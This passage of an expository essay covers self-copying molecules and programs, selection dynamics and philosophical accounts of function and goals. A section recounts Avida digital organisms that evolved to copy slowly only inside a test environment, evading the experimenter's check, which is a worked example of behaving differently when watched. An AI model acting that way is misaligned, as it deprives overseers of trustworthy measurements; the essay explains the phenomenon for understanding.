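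To get round the error threshold, Eigen and Schuster (1978), in *The Hypercycle*, analysed a ring of self-copying molecules in which each one helps to copy the next. The ring can hold more information than any single molecule, since each member stays short enough to copy accurately. But because the members help each other, a ring's growth rate rises roughly with the square of its concentration. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, call the result "once-for-ever" selection, in which even a much more efficient newcomer can hardly replace an established ring. Eigen and Schuster thought this might explain why all life uses one genetic code. The explanation remains theoretical, since as of 2016 nobody had demonstrated a hypercycle in the laboratory.

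*Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) simulates five restaurants of equal quality. Each new guest picks a restaurant with probability proportional to (n + 1)^α, where n is the number of guests already there, and guests leave at random. With α = 1, the restaurants become unequally popular, but the lead changes during the evening. With α sufficiently above 1, one restaurant dominates, and an outsider might easily conclude that its food was better.

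Jansson also discusses a model of language decline by Abrams and Strogatz. Let x be the share of people who speak one of two languages and s its relative status, between 0 and 1. People switch to a language at a rate that depends on its status and on its share raised to the power α. With c as a constant for the overall rate of switching, the equation is

dx/dt = cx(1 − x)[s·x^(α − 1) − (1 − s)(1 − x)^(α − 1)]

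This is the replicator equation for two variants, with α in place of q. If α is 2 and the two languages have status 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is again 40 per cent. The higher-status language dies out if less than 40 per cent of the population speaks it at the start. With suitable parameters, the model fits historical figures for Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua well, although this does not rule out other causes.

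An experiment by Salganik and colleagues, which Jansson cites, gives more direct evidence that copying can weaken the link between quality and success. Participants chose among unfamiliar songs, and only some could see what other people had chosen. Among those who couldn't, success was more evenly spread and it was easier to predict which songs would do well. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a similar effect in AI training, where one of two equally rewarded routes to an answer can become more likely than the other because the model happened to sample it more often early on.

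### Selection that makes the average worse

Under the law of rising growth, average fitness still increases, but it may end below the highest possible value. In the example, it reaches 1 if the worse variant takes over and 1.5 if the better one does. When fitness depends on which other variants are present, the average can fall.

The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In Jansson's version, two companies earn 2 each if both keep their prices up. If one undercuts the other, it earns 3 and its rival earns nothing, and if both undercut, they earn 1 each. Suppose earnings represent fitness, companies meet at random, and a share x of them keep prices up. Those companies have fitness 2x, while undercutters have fitness 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, which is always higher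 by 1. Under the replicator equation, the fitter variant gains at every step, so undercutting takes over from any starting share above zero, even though average fitness, 1 + x, falls from nearly 2 to 1 as it spreads.

Headlines could follow the same course. A headline that withholds the key fact might get a site extra clicks but make readers slightly less likely to visit any news site. Withholding can then spread until every site has less traffic than it started with.

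In the hawk–dove game, selection can maintain a mix of two strategies. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. Hawks fight each other, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C. Doves share with each other and retreat from hawks. If C is greater than V, the proportion of hawks settles at V/C, because each type does better when it is rare. With V = 2 and C = 4, half the population are hawks, and the average payoff is 0.5 for both types. Doves in an all-dove population would each get 1 on average, but a single hawk could invade it.

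Selection need not settle on a stable mixture. Suppose that alarming headlines draw readers away from plain ones, mocking headlines draw them away from alarming ones, and plain headlines draw them away from mocking ones, as in rock, paper, scissors. Let the growth per copy of each style be the share of the style it beats minus the share of the style that beats it. If 60 per cent of headlines are alarming and the rest divide equally, mocking headlines grow at a rate of 0.4 and plain ones shrink at the same rate. Once mocking headlines are common, plain ones recover, and then alarming ones return. Average growth is zero throughout. In continuous time the product of the three shares stays constant, so the shares keep cycling and never approach a fixed mixture.

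If copying happens in rounds, the swings get wider. Each round multiplies the three shares by factors that average 1, and the product of three such factors is below 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore keeps falling, which brings one style or another closer to extinction.

### Chance in small populations

The equations treat shares as continuous quantities, but copies come in whole numbers. A catchy headline leaves 1.10 copies on average, and a particular headline may leave none. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent random events do, the probability S that the line from one headline survives satisfies 1 − S = e^(−1.10S), because the line dies out only if every copy's line does. This gives an S of about 0.18. A new wording that is 10 per cent better than its rivals disappears by chance about 82 per cent of the time if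 it begins as a single headline, and about 14 per cent of the time if it begins as ten.

For a population of fixed size N, a standard approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a single copy with relative advantage s eventually takes over:

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a network of 20 bots, a wording that is 1 per cent worse than the others takes over about 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an equally good one, so selection hardly affects the outcome. Among 1,000 bots, the worse wording's chance falls below one in twenty billion, while an equally good wording still has one chance in a thousand. If a pattern has become universal in a small group, that is little reason to assume it had any advantage.

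Chance also removes variants that selection would protect. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* reports simulations of ten types under the law of falling growth, with populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In an infinite population, any number of types could coexist, even with the 19-fold differences in copying rate used in some runs. Random fluctuations are larger in smaller populations and can drive some types extinct.

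When growth per copy rises with share, however, a small population can help a better variant. If k is 1.5 for the better variant and 1 for its rival, the better variant must pass 40 per cent of the population before selection favours it, and only chance can take it that far. A single copy has at most a one in four chance of reaching 40 per cent among ten bots, where that means four copies, and at most a one in 400 chance among 1,000 bots, where it means 400. A variant that cannot spread in a large population may therefore establish itself in a small, isolated group.

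## Copying that arose unplanned in chemistry and software

The equations for competing loops assume variants that already copy themselves. Chemists and programmers have tested whether copying can arise without being designed, and whether selection then follows. In several of their experiments, self-reinforcement arose easily but selection was hard to produce.

### Molecules that make one another

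A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up. In an autocatalytic network, molecules speed up one another's formation. For example, A may help B to form, while B helps C and C helps A. The American biologist Stuart Kauffman, who thought life might have begun this way, required every member of such a network to have a catalyst inside the network and to be able to form, step by step, from simple "food" molecules in the surroundings. He expected networks to evolve without genes because some would reproduce faster than others.

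Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010), in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*, tested a related idea on a model by Doron Lancet and his collaborators. In the model, small clusters of molecules take in more molecules, and those already inside speed up the entry of others. A cluster splits in two when it reaches a certain size. It can pass on only its composition, the number of molecules of each kind. Some compositions recur through many splittings, so Lancet's group treated them as a kind of genome.

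Vasas and her co-authors first analysed a small version completely. It had ten kinds of molecule, and its clusters started with three molecules, grew to six and split in half, so there were 220 possible starting compositions. They calculated how often each one would give rise to each of the others, and found that compositions copied themselves very poorly. Even the most common composition arose more often from other compositions than from its own reproduction.

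They then gave a growth advantage to a rare composition, ranked 196th out of 220. It became about a fifth more common but moved up only a few places. When they favoured the fifth most common composition instead, it gained 3.6 per cent, and the top 24 stayed in the same order. A larger simulation, with 100 kinds of molecule and 1,500 clusters, behaved almost the same with selection as without it.

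In this model, a few very strong catalytic links largely determine what any cluster turns into. Clusters vary and can grow at different rates, but their differences disappear too soon for selection to have much effect. The result is stronger because the researchers deliberately selected for a chosen composition, and even that barely shifted the population towards it.

### Cores that a compartment can inherit

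*Evolution before genes* (Vasas, Fernando and colleagues, 2012), which Kauffman co-authored, examined his own model. The model's molecules are chains of two kinds of unit. Chains can join or break, and each chain has some chance of catalysing any given reaction. Self-sustaining networks form if catalysis is common enough, but no known chemistry of random chains comes close to the required level.

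The team enclosed these networks in compartments that grow and split. In the original version, a network always settled into the same composition, so there was no variation for selection to act on. The team then let some molecules eliminate others, which produced several stable compositions. But compartments either stayed in one composition or switched between them, regardless of which composition selection favoured.

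Selection worked only in a third version, in which rare uncatalysed reactions produced new molecules. Most of these disappeared, but in 5 of 460 runs at least one completed a loop of reactions that kept producing its own members. The team calls such a loop, or a group of linked loops, a core. A single molecule of a core is enough to restart the whole core and the production of the other molecules it helps to make. So when a compartment splits, a daughter inherits the core if it receives at least one of the core's molecules.

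The core made compartments grow faster, so most compartments in a population of 100 had it. When the researchers gave compartments without the core a 1 per cent advantage, those became the most common type. Rare reactions and the loss of cores at division produced variation, and the cores' ability to regrow provided retention. Selection occurred because compartments that grew faster divided sooner. The researchers had built the compartments, and the rule that they split at a certain size, into the model.

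However, a core holds only one bit of heritable information, since a compartment either has it or doesn't. Ten independent cores would allow 1,024 types, far fewer than even a short gene allows. The team doubts that such networks could produce novelty indefinitely.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Ribozymes are RNA molecules that act as catalysts. Ameta, Arsène and colleagues (2021), in *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks*, used pieces of a ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus*. The pieces assemble into ribozymes that join further pieces into more ribozymes. The team changed single letters at two short sites to make 16 variants and control which variants helped to make which. They mixed random selections of these variants in about 20,000 microscopic droplets, which gave 1,837 different networks, and measured what each network had produced after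 an hour.

Networks of the same size differed up to sixfold in output, and those with more and stronger catalytic links tended to grow more. But adding another ribozyme changed the faster-growing networks less. The changes were largest when the network's links were weak and the added ribozyme catalysed reactions that no existing member did. The team concludes that evolution needs an intermediate density of links, because a network with too few grows poorly and one with too many hardly varies.

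The team mixed each droplet afresh, so no droplet had descendants and the experiment did not test selection. Heredity was also weak. The pieces can stick together and catalyse reactions before they are permanently joined, so the mixture tends towards a composition set by the pieces supplied, whatever ribozymes came from an earlier network. In *Multispecies autocatalytic RNA reaction networks in coacervates*, Ameta, Kumar and colleagues (2023) have since got the *Azoarcus* system to reproduce inside coacervates, dense liquid droplets that could serve as compartments.

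Sokolskyi, Cuevas Zuviria and colleagues (2024), in *From messy chemistry to ecology*, looked for heredity in much simpler ingredients, including formic acid, methanol and the mineral pyrite. Every day for ten generations, they moved a fifth of the liquid from each of 20 vials into a fresh mixture. In many generations, a vial resembled its parent more than it resembled other vials, but only when the team focused on the chemicals that behaved most consistently. They describe their evidence of heritability as direct "if weak". Because a fifth of each new vial came straight from its parent, some resemblance would be expected even without self-reinforcement. The team also continued every line of vials regardless of what it contained, so there was no selection among the lines.

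The strongest laboratory case of selection involves copiers that chemists designed. *Darwinian Evolution Emerges in Synthetic Chemical Systems* describes small building blocks that link into rings, which stack into fibres. Stirring breaks the fibres, and each piece grows at its ends, so the fibres multiply. When the fibres bind a certain dye under light, they produce a reactive form of oxygen that converts raw building blocks into the precursors from which fibres grow. In a reactor with a constant supply of material, the fibres that were best at this conversion took over. *Selection for Photocatalytic Function through Darwinian Evolution of Synthetic Self-Replicators* (2024) reports this result both when rings of three blocks competed with rings of six and when versions of the six-block ring competed with each other.

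Here variation came from the rings' size and make-up, retention from growth on existing fibres, and selection from competition for material. The chemists chose the blocks, the dye and the light, but did not pick out the best fibres. Successful rings can also be replaced. *Evolving chemical system changes its environment* (University of Groningen, 2023) describes an experiment in which six-block rings under strong light made their surroundings so oxidising that their own growth slowed, and three-block rings replaced them.

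### Tierra's parasites

Programmers can start with a program that already copies itself and see what it turns into. Around 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray did this in Tierra, a simulated computer. He wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions, and its descendants filled Tierra's memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs competed for processing time and memory, and that mutations changed them.

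Parasites soon appeared. One type was only 45 instructions long and had lost the part of the ancestor that did the copying. It ran the copying instructions of a neighbouring program instead, and because it was short, it took less time to copy. Ray had not planned this, but he had supplied the first copier and a machine on which one program could run another's instructions. Tierra therefore shows what selection can do once copying exists, but not how copying starts. Biologists have seen similar parasites in test tubes, where RNA that encodes its own copying enzyme gives rise to shorter RNA that doesn't encode the enzyme and depends on enzymes encoded by other RNA.

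Starting with a copier doesn't guarantee that it will spread either. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, Coreworld, in which a fairly complex hand-made copier failed to take over and eventually died out because its own copying introduced errors.

### Copiers from random programs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used no ancestor in their own experiments. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their main language extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing, except that a zero can end a loop. The instructions move two pointers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a stretch of code.

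In each round, the software joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one long program and then separates the halves. Code and data occupy the same string, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. At first, most of this rewriting is haphazard. But if a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into its partner's half, both programs end up with that loop. The number of programs is fixed, so each new copy replaces another program.

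The researchers did not score the programs. Variation came from random bytes, occasional mutations and programs rewriting one another. Programs stayed in the soup until something overwrote them, which provided retention, and the limited space made selection possible. The researchers had built in a copying instruction, strings of equal length and the pairing of programs.

They detected a takeover by measuring how far the soup could be compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. Copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Several controls addressed the possibility that the copiers had been there from the start or came from mutation alone:

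- When the researchers stopped each run after 128 rounds, only 3 of 1,000 soups showed a takeover.
- When they planted one hand-written copier in each soup, 22 per cent showed a takeover within the same 128 rounds. A copier that existed at the start would therefore often have been noticed, though many are destroyed before they spread.
- With no mutation, takeovers were about as common as before. With no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half the runs had one.

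The copiers kept changing after the first ones appeared. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first copier could not handle zeros. Zeros spread through the soup before a new family of copiers took over. In an experiment that simulated the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the early copiers moved data through a temporary store called the stack. Copiers that used the chip's instruction for moving whole blocks of memory usually replaced them.

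Another set-up used one long string of Forth code, with execution starting at random points. Many of the copiers had a long stretch of useless code before a short working part. Starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error, so the padding made errors less likely, but it also meant fewer copies. An engineer might have added padding for the same reason, although nothing in the system represented the risk of an error.

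Whether copiers arose depended heavily on the programming language. In one version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over nearly all runs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier the team could write took 60 bytes, and none arose by itself. None arose in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, even after billions of executions. Hand-written copiers often took over in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so selection was possible there once a copier existed.

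### Finding a copier and spreading it

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google group. Compression reveals a copier only after it has spread, so they wrote a test for single programs. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations in several parallel branches. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

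They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding a copier.

| Where the programs came from | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in a soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that programs write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
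| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so the copy lands in the right place. With these last proportions, even changing one byte in 200 at each step produced copiers faster than interaction did.

Interaction was still about six times faster than plain random sampling. A likely reason is that the programs' rewriting makes useful bytes more common. The researchers could also do this by hand, but only because they knew which bytes were instructions, so the comparison partly replaces one built-in advantage with another. Pargellis and Koza had separately found copiers in earlier work, through random starting programs, mutation or random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the broader idea back to Nils Barricelli,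 whose self-copying patterns of numbers also arose from simple local rules.

To spread, however, a copier must meet other programs and replace them, so a soup of isolated, mutating programs is never taken over. Knierim and colleagues also tried cancelling any interaction that took the repeated combining of code past a certain limit. Copiers still appeared, a little later under the strictest limits that allowed copying at all, but they did not take over the soup. The first copier can therefore arise by chance, without selection, but selection among copiers begins only when they can overwrite other programs.

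*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added a task. Random programs occupied a grid divided into regions, each with its own polynomial to calculate, and programs that solved the local problem interacted more often. The experimenters designed this reward, but they did not reward copying directly, and the system itself never copied a program. Over a million rounds, copying and problem-solving consistently appeared together. A program that solved its polynomial but couldn't copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could.

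### Organisms that slowed down under test

When researchers add a test to a system of this kind, selection also acts on how well programs perform in the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes about evolving software. In many of them, what a researcher measured differed from what the researcher wanted. One anecdote comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who helped to develop Avida. Like Tierra, Avida starts with a hand-written program that copies itself, but its programs, called digital organisms, get extra running time for performing calculations and can then copy themselves faster.

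Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates without their also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stopped rising for a while, as expected, but then began to rise again.

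The test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those numbers and copied quickly when they received others, so they passed the test and then outcompeted the rest of the population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. That helped, but copying speeds still rose, because some organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them at random half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from them afterwards.

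In this case, mutation supplied the variation and copying preserved it, but selection came from two sources. Competition in the main population favoured fast copying, and the test removed organisms that copied fast while Ofria's system was measuring them. Together they favoured organisms that copied fast only outside the test. To do this, an organism needed only an instruction that made copying depend on the input, and it didn't need to know that a test existed. Ofria stopped the increase by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any organism there that copied faster than its ancestors.

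## When a selected pattern counts as having a goal

The digital organisms that got past Charles Ofria's test contained an instruction that made copying depend on the input. Someone reading their code would naturally say that the instruction was there *to* fool the test, much as biologists say that zebras have stripes to keep off biting flies. Step 6 of the argument is that what selection leaves behind behaves as if persistence were its aim. How strong that claim is depends on how literally we take the "to". Philosophers of biology have three main answers, which look for purpose in a feature's history, in a system's response to disturbance, or in the way a system keeps itself going.

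### What a feature is for

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright tried to define what biologists mean by a function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote his definition, on which the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the blood moves because the heart is there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them.

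Wright's definition covers too much. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to release gas. Similarly, a queue outside a bank is there because it frightens depositors, and it frightens them because it is there. Any self-reinforcing process fits the definition, since its output helps explain why it continues, so every such process would have a function before any selection had taken place.

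In the early 1980s the philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan avoided this result with their selected-effects account, in which a feature's function is the effect that led selection to favour earlier instances of it. The leak has no function because no earlier leaks outlasted their rivals by releasing gas.

*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) illustrates the account with zebra stripes. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is part of why stripes are common now. This explanation relies on flies having avoided earlier zebras, so no effect has to come before its cause. Garson doubts that selection can also explain why a particular zebra has stripes, which depends on what it inherited and how it developed.

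An appeal to history also explains malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. In the network of headline bots, leaving out the key fact has the function of drawing clicks if such headlines spread because the omission draws clicks. If readers were clicking because of the photographs, the photographs have that function and the wording has none.

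### Hard rocks on a beach

Millikan and Neander restricted functions to things that reproduce or get copied, a restriction Garson considers arbitrary. Neurons don't reproduce, yet some outlast others because of their shape or connections. An infant who discovers that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one will use it more often, though cries don't reproduce either. Garson defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to be differentially reproduced or differentially retained in a population. If he is right, a habit strengthened by reinforcement learning can have a function even though no answer is a copy of an earlier one.

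The philosopher Brandon Conley replies that the older theory can already handle neurons. The mechanism that prunes connections in the brain evolved in the ordinary way and has a function of its own. A connection that the mechanism keeps can derive its function from the mechanism's function.

Justine Kingsbury raised a more awkward problem with the example of rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away, while hard ones remain because they are hard. If retention without reproduction were enough to give something a function, hardness would have the function of resisting erosion, and a hard rock that wore away anyway would have malfunctioned. Biologists don't talk about rocks like this, and Garson thinks a definition of function should respect how they use the word.

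Garson first replied that selection takes place in populations, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson answered that each rock in a pile touches only its neighbours, while members of a population affect many others. Peter Schulte countered with rocks that crash into one another as they fall down a mountain, and Conley with rocks in a tumbler.

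In 2024 Garson revised his definition to require that the members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Two mice racing for one food pellet meet this condition, because whichever gets the pellet deprives the other of it. A mouse that falls off a ledge and injures another does not, and neither do colliding rocks.

The revised definition rules out functions for rocks but perhaps not for clay crystals, which Garson also wants to exclude. The philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection. Crystals growing in the same solution use up the same dissolved minerals, so they seem to satisfy the revised definition.

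Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, accepts that hard rocks have a function but calls it weak and uninteresting. He points out that Lewontin's bacteria undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use and so don't affect one another. He would measure how much function a trait has by how much adaptive change selection has produced, perhaps with the Price equation. Garson wants functions to be facts that don't depend on anyone's choice. He replies that unless we define a population by how its members interact, its boundaries depend on the observer, who might count the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America.

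Headlines have functions on either view, since bots copy them and the headlines compete for the same readers. The dispute matters more for persistence selection, where nothing reproduces. Even there, both sides agree on what happened to the rocks but disagree about whether to call resistance to erosion a function. Calling it a function is no reason to expect a hard rock to move up the beach when the tide comes in.

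### The same end from different starts

Something can have a function without having a goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process. According to Okasha, the philosopher Ernest Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to reach its goal from several starting points or by several routes, and to keep heading there when something disturbs it. The human body, for example, brings the water content of the blood back to about 90 per cent whether it has become too high or too low.

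The biologist Daniel McShea has developed this approach. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines the two features as plasticity, which is finding a trajectory from different starting points, and persistence, which is returning to that trajectory after a disturbance. Merely lasting, as a hard rock does, is not persistence in this sense. McShea's account requires no intentions. He explains both features by a larger structure that surrounds a thing and guides its movement.

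A whole population can pass this behavioural test. When a headline's growth per copy doesn't depend on its share of the population, the most effective headline takes over from any starting share above zero, chance aside, and recovers if someone deletes half its copies. When growth per copy rises with share, the winner depends on the starting shares. If headlines beat one another in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the population never settles. A population's growth law can therefore affect whether it seems to have a goal, even when the headlines are the same.

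But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably exclude the marble because they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Mossio and colleagues report Bedau's objection that definitions based on feedback still fail to separate goal-directed systems from ones that merely settle into equilibrium. The network of headlines is uncomfortably similar to the marble, because the better wording's share rises until little is left to replace, and nothing in the network measures how much remains.

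Behaviour can also leave the goal uncertain. Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them fairly constant. Experiments with artificial light can show that they respond to light. Wright thought the movement's function was to keep the oxygen supply constant, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. In either case, the goal of the behaviour is constant light, but selection favoured it for a different benefit. In a lake where light and safety go together, an observer might not be able to tell which of the two the plankton were following, but under an experimenter's lamp they might follow the light into danger.

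A system can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. A salmon will try to return to the stream where it hatched even if the stream has since dried up, so signals from the stream can't be directing it. Okasha concludes from such problems that anyone who wants goal-directedness to be an objective property should look for something inside the system. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

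### Purpose before selection

Mossio and colleagues also look inside the system, but for self-maintenance rather than representation. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises more wax, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases, so the burning that produces the flame also depends on it. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence closure and argue that it is enough for a basic kind of purpose. The effects of the burning explain why it exists, and closure sets a standard for the reactions, because the flame goes out unless they proceed in a certain way. Hurricanes also have closure, and neither they nor flames have to come from a population in which weaker ones lost out.

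Having a purpose in this sense doesn't give a system's parts functions. For that, Mossio and colleagues require three things:

- The part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
- The system produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces several distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. The oxygen an animal breathes fails the second, so it is useful to the animal but has no function. The chemicals in a flame fail the third because they all combine to produce a single pattern.

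Mossio and colleagues wrote about physical, chemical and living systems. If their account also covers social processes, a bank run would have a minimal purpose, because withdrawals cause the fear that causes more withdrawals. This conflicts with the claim that a single loop pursues nothing, which is where the argument about loops starts. The conflict is less serious than it looks, because the purpose is so slight. A flame, for example, does not move to another candle when its wax runs low. A critic can also accept that a flame goes out unless it vaporises wax without accepting that it is supposed to vaporise wax.

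The organisational account has one clear advantage in that it describes what a system does now. Suppose an online group adopts a rule that stops a quarrel from breaking it up. On the organisational account, the rule can have a function from the first day, whereas on Garson's it acquires one only after it has lasted because of that effect. The two accounts also differ over a feature that selection once favoured but that no longer does anything. Selected-effects theorists may say it still has its function, while Mossio and colleagues would say it used to have one.

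Reproduction is harder for Mossio and colleagues to explain. An animal's reproductive organs don't maintain the animal itself, and the threat in a chain letter doesn't preserve the paper it is typed on. They suggest that the self-maintaining system in such cases is a larger one that includes many generations, but admit that the theory of such systems still has to be worked out. They returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

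Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, find evolutionary ideas useful for understanding how agents learn, but not sufficient to define an agent. They think self-maintenance supplies something evolution leaves out, so for a definition they turn to theories of how the first living things used energy to sustain and copy themselves.

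### A virus, a chain letter, a moth and a planner

Selection, feedback and planning can each make something look purposeful, and any of them can occur without the others.

| Example | Function from past selection | Correction by feedback | Represented goal used in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus particle | Its surface proteins attach to cells | None while it drifts | None |
| Chain letter | A threat gets the letter copied | None | None in the letter |
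| Moth at a lamp | Its reflexes keep it level in flight | It keeps adjusting its position to the light | Probably none |
| Person catching a train | Memory and foresight have functions, but catching this train need not | The person checks the time and walks faster | The person imagines arriving and chooses a route |

When many people become immune to one strain of a virus, strains that their antibodies recognise less well can take over, just as new headlines replaced the banned one. This happens because some virus particles leave more copies than others. The particles themselves don't correct anything, and one that drifts past a cell cannot turn round and try again.

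A moth circling a lamp is correcting its course. High-speed film suggests that many flying insects circle lamps because of a reflex for telling which way is up, not because the light attracts them. They keep their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings, which is normally the sky. Near a lamp, this reflex tilts them towards the bulb and can keep them circling it. The feedback still works, but its result no longer serves the function that selection favoured it for.

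A planner represents a goal, predicts what several actions would lead to, and chooses between them by how well the predicted results fit the goal. A thermostat's setting arguably represents a temperature, but the thermostat doesn't plan, because it doesn't compare different ways of reaching that temperature. The representation need not be conscious, and Okasha notes that cognitive scientists already apply the idea to parts of organisms as well as whole ones.

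Experiments can help show whether an animal has such a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria, which Okasha explains with rats pressing a lever for food. The first is that the rat's action depends on whether it still wants the result. If researchers make the food unappealing, a rat that meets this criterion stops pressing, while a rat that keeps pressing does so out of habit. The second is that the rat can learn the change when researchers make the food depend on a different action. Okasha considers the second too strict as a general requirement for having goals, because an animal may act on something like beliefs and desires without reasoning about what its actions cause.

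Watching an animal without intervening can mislead us about whether a represented goal guides its behaviour. *Portia* spiders appear to study a route carefully before making long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. But Okasha cites experiments showing that the spider uses a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. He thinks represented goals probably do guide the behaviour of some animals, and he discusses scrub jays, which delay hiding food if other birds are watching.

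Dennett saw no sharp boundary between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. He thought it more useful to ask whether treating something as having beliefs and desires helps to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right about the boundary, but that there are still clear cases on both sides. The difference matters for prediction, because anyone who thought the spider could plan would expect it to cope with obstacles that its rule about lines could not handle.

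### Executing an adaptation

Even an animal that plans rarely plans to maximise its fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that selection has built up because of its effects, and an organism executes one by behaving in the way the adaptation causes. Selection can't adjust an animal's behaviour to its present situation.

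The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins still like the foods that helped their ancestors when calories were scarce. If the goal of human taste buds were to maximise fitness, these people would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions do not explain an organism's present design. In their view, if an organism behaves adaptively now, other than by chance, that is because selection built its adaptations in the past and the present still resembles the past in the ways that matter to those adaptations. This leads to a test for distinguishing a fitness-seeker, meaning something motivated to do well by whatever process selects it, from an adaptation-executer. When conditions change, a fitness-seeker should change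 its behaviour as soon as it understands the change, while an adaptation-executer carries on as before, even if it does worse as a result, until learning or further selection changes it.

Something can execute instructions and pursue a goal at the same time. A chess program executes instructions to search for winning moves. Selection could in principle build an adaptation that worked out how to maximise fitness and then did it. But showing that selection produced something doesn't show that it has this adaptation. People, for example, can understand fitness and make elaborate plans, yet many of them use contraception.

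Dennett's idea of free-floating rationales explains why it is tempting to think otherwise. A feature has a free-floating rationale when there is a reason for it that nobody, including the organism, has ever represented. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. This benefit is a good reason for the behaviour and explains why selection favoured it, but the chick doesn't need to know the reason, and natural selection has no mind in which to represent it. Similarly, there is a reason for headlines to leave out the key fact, although no bot represents that reason and perhaps no programmer ever thought of it.

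Biologists often find such reasons by imagining that an organism is choosing a strategy. Gardner (2019) defends the habit because people are much better at solving some logical problems when they think about agents with goals, and because the resulting models can yield testable predictions. But Godfrey-Smith has called this way of thinking "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* records Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith gave neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument for the charge, but then examines the dangers of thinking this way. Gardner's defence is strong when the aim is to find out why a feature spread, but it doesn't support the belief that the organism with the feature represents the reason.

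### Parts that share a purpose

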